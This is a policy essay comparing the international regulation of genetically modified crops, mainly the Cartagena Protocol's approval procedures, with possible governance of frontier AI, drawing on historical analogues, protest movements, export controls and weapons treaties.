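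The comparison between AI and GM crops is weakest on expert opinion. According to the abstract, most scientists and policy elites consider the technology's products safe, though some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. This is accurate for GM food, but some of the gravest warnings about frontier AI come from leading researchers such as Bengio. A government that dismissed fears about AI would therefore be ignoring many scientists, whereas one that overrode public fear of GM maize was following most scientists' advice.

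In Bioneers' *The Illusion of Control* (2025), environmental lawyer Claire Cummings draws the opposite lesson from biotechnology. She blames industry influence and deregulation for the spread of GM crops and sees AI on the same path. Her argument holds only if GM crops needed stricter rules, so it will mainly persuade people who already think they did.

*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, covers flight, biotechnology and the internet, and discusses whether existing principles and authorities could handle some of AI's risks. The American agencies that regulate GM crops could rely on powers they already had over pesticides, plants and food, but Congress has given no agency a comparable power over general-purpose AI.

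### RAND's genetic precedent is about laboratories

Vermeer's 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The genetic engineering case covers scientists' attempt to pause their own laboratory work, not crops or trade. In the early 1970s, leading researchers stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. Laboratories everywhere respected the pause until the Asilomar meeting of 1975, which let the work resume under restrictions.

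Scientists had less success restraining gene editing in human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations, and he later went to prison. Other researchers knew about the work but did not stop it. Vermeer thinks the earlier pause succeeded because a small community agreed on a narrow set of technical risks. He concludes that a pause on AI is unlikely to work without similar agreement. He adds that even many of the people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause ignored it.

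That conclusion is plausible for researchers, but it is little guide to how importing governments will behave, because nobody was trying to export the Asilomar scientists' bacteria to countries such as Zambia. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues from the history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology that self-policing by experts is never enough.

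Vermeer's report has a table of the features that matter most for governance, but it has no column for AI. In the table below, the first three columns of answers are his, and the last two apply his questions to GM crops and frontier AI.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Genetic engineering | GM crops | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
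| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing developers | Yes | No | No | Fairly high | High for training, low for copying |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | No | Yes | Seed | Chips, but not copied models |

The weakest step in Vermeer's argument is matching different kinds of AI to different precedents. He suggests nuclear-style rules for dangerous AI that needs scarce equipment, and something closer to the norms of genetic engineering for dangerous AI that is cheap to develop. He accepts that this works only if developers' work separates into such categories. But frontier AI resembles nuclear technology only until somebody releases or steals a model, after which it resembles encryption, so a single model can move from one category to the other on the day its weights become public.

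### Protests as a way to stop AI

In *Go Mobilize?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, charlieh943 asks whether protests could bring about an American pause on AI, as they helped to stop GM crops in Europe. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and surveyed six historians. He also wrote the companion piece *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), and discloses that he has joined AI protests.

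In his account, European opposition to GM crops grew quickly after events that had little to do with the crops' safety. Mad cow disease became a scandal in March 1996, the month GM crops arrived, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep followed in February 1997. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Small protests won wide coverage, supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and Green parties in several governments took up the cause. He concludes that a pause on AI would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because AI protesters lacked such political allies.

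The comparison with GM crops is weakest where it moves from stopping sales to stopping development. European protesters kept GM crops out of European fields, but the companies carried on elsewhere. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from the pro-innovation think tank ITIF, describes academic laboratories abandoning the field and the industry moving most of its assets to the Americas. An American pause on AI would have to stop the leading developers in their home country, which GM protesters never managed. The author also judged in 2023 that biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies, but he expected this might change quickly.

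A minister would find it harder to dismiss AI protesters as ignorant of the technology than to dismiss opponents of GM crops. Greenpeace and farmers led the campaign against GM crops, whereas many AI researchers have joined the protests against AI, as the author noted in a later comment.

### Seed, remote services and copied files

Genetically modified seed crosses the border once and can then multiply inside the importing country. Most people use frontier AI as a remote service, so customs officers have no shipment to hold, which weakens the case for a consent procedure like the Protocol's. A government can order internet providers to block the service, but users can get around the block. *Go Mobilize?* reports a 400% rise in downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023.

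A remote service is also easier to withdraw than seed, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June 2026. The irreversibility argument that persuaded Kenya's appeal judges is much weaker for a chatbot its developer can switch off, so long interim orders like theirs are harder to justify for AI services. The argument is stronger for open-weight models than it was for maize, because copies can spread without waiting for a growing season.

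Encryption is a better guide to how export controls on copied models might work. For about two decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it, and American software companies seem to have lost sales to foreign competitors. The weaker versions companies built for export also left security flaws that lasted for years.

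AI chips are physical goods, and a treaty could reward members with access to them. Hatz describes a proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict other countries' access to key inputs. The Cartagena Protocol has no such penalty for non-members. But the United States has the most power over the supply of advanced chips, so restricting supply would help an American-led agreement far more than a treaty that importing countries wrote without the United States.

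### Who benefits from the technology

GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. Shoppers got slightly cheaper food at best, so Europeans could refuse GM food without noticing much difference. More than a billion people use AI directly, and they make a ban harder to impose, as Filipino growers of GM maize did. Long refusals like India's of GM aubergine and Kenya's of GM maize are therefore less likely for AI products already in wide use.

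These users have less reason to defend models that do not exist yet. *Go Mobilize?* points out that a pause on training would leave current chatbots in place, and cites a poll in which people who used AI tools more often were also more worried about AI. Voters might well want to keep their current assistant and slow down its successor. That choice never arose with GM crops, because the early varieties were already the product farmers wanted.

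### Few developers and close rivals

A handful of companies dominated GM seed, but public institutes also bred GM crops in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. A similar institute could adapt an open-weight AI model but could not afford to train a frontier one. Governments that worry about foreign control are therefore less able to build their own alternative, and are likely to fear dependence more than they did with crops. That fear may lead them to demand access and local investment more often than to refuse the technology.

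Having few AI developers should make an agreement easier to monitor, but competition makes it harder to reach. Seed companies also competed, but a competitor's better seeds did not threaten national security. Hatz reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Spending on safety can increase the overall risk in the model, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

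### Military value

Unlike genetically modified crops, AI has military uses. India could let court cases delay GM mustard for years and import more cooking oil instead, but a major power that delayed its own AI developers would worry about what its rivals were doing. That worry makes the United States and China less likely to take strict precautions at home than Europe was with crops, and less willing to let foreigners inspect their laboratories.

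AI's military value also gives exporting governments a reason to restrict sales, as the United States did with encryption. Poorer countries may therefore work harder to get access to AI than to keep models out.

### Harm that does not stay where it starts

The Protocol mostly treats a GM crop as a risk to the country that receives it, though some critics fear that growing similar crops worldwide could cause failures across connected ecosystems.

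Some AI harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, are as local as those from genetically modified crops. But import rules are nearly useless if someone abroad makes a pathogen with a model's help, or if a foreign developer loses control of its model. The best biosafety comparison is a gene drive released in a neighbouring country, and the Protocol's parties have produced only voluntary guidance on that risk. This is discouraging evidence about global AI risks, though governments might have done more if a gene drive had already escaped.

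### Substitutes

Europe lost little by refusing to grow GM crops because it could still import them. According to ITIF, Europe was the world's largest importer of GM commodities until China recently overtook it. European research suffered more. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, according to *Go Mobilize?*, partly because activists destroyed the plots.

A government that distrusts one AI developer can turn to another, or to an open-weight Chinese model, so it loses little by refusing a single company. It would lose much more by refusing AI altogether, because AI has no substitute comparable to conventional maize, which does the same job as genetically modified maize at nearly the same price. Selective bans are therefore more likely than general ones.

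Europe's compromise could still recur in a different form. A country might ban some use of AI at home but keep buying software, translations or designs that foreign companies produce with it. The work would move abroad, as GM farming did, and local regulators would know less about how it was done.

### A 270-day decision on a frontier model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. If it had asked that day to sell the model in a country that applied the Protocol's 270-day limit to AI, the decision would be due on 6 August 2027.

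The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*). An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 10 points (14 × 270/365) during a 270-day decision, so the regulator would be ruling on a model that scored 174 when the best one elsewhere scored about 184.

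If the regulator also paused the review period for 243 days to wait for local data, as in the earlier maize example, it would decide in April 2028 and the gap would be about 20 points. The 30 days of early access that the American government can request correspond to roughly one point.

Applications would also pile up. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied Anthropic's. A regulator would have received two leading models to assess within about a week of each other, and their successors would probably have arrived before it decided on either.

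GM crops spread quickly too. *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* (Kenneally and O'Farrell, 2026) reports that their area grew more than 34-fold between 1996 and 2002, which works out at about 80% a year. But the product changed slowly. A farmer who waits 270 days for herbicide-tolerant soybeans may miss a planting season but then gets much the same seed as everyone else.

Waiting would have some value, because by August 2027 the regulator could study nine months of accidents and misuse in other countries. But by then most of the country's citizens would want a newer model, to which that record would be less relevant. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so people might also be able to download a model about as capable as the one still under review.

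The index measures ability rather than danger, and its trend could slow down or speed up. Even so, a country that copied the Protocol's timetable would probably have to exempt most updates, approve developers instead of models, or drop the rule as India did. Otherwise, its regulator would fall behind even with enough staff, which few of the biosafety regulators had.

### Weapons treaties as a rival precedent

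Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might reasonably study agreements on nuclear or chemical weapons instead of genetically modified crops. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and concludes that verification is essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice, which the suspected member may not refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and while the Soviet Union was a member it ran a secret weapons programme that defectors later revealed.

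The Cartagena Protocol also has no inspectors. An importing country reads the exporter's file but has no right under the protocol to visit the laboratory. The weapons agreements are a better guide for a treaty limiting the training of dangerous models, because they restrict what states do at home.

They are less useful for predicting whether governments would sign such a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other. The Soviet Union had earlier rejected an American plan for international control, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Even existing agreements can break down, as when Russia suspended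 its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

Biosafety shows how governments handle a product that many people want and whose dangers are disputed. The chemical weapons treaty never had to deal with anything like the Indian cotton growers, because there was no comparable public demand for nerve gas. The weapons agreements also rely heavily on international inspectors or on the two rival powers checking each other, so they provide little evidence about whether more than a hundred governments can each build a competent regulator, or what happens when courts and trade panels overrule one.

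The treaties also differ in what they offer members. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical agencies attract countries by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. The Protocol mainly offered help with regulation, which did not appeal to the United States. An AI treaty could offer access to models and computing power, which most governments want. That might persuade countries without frontier developers to accept inspections and limits, but the United States and China already have models and computing power, so they would need a different reason to join.
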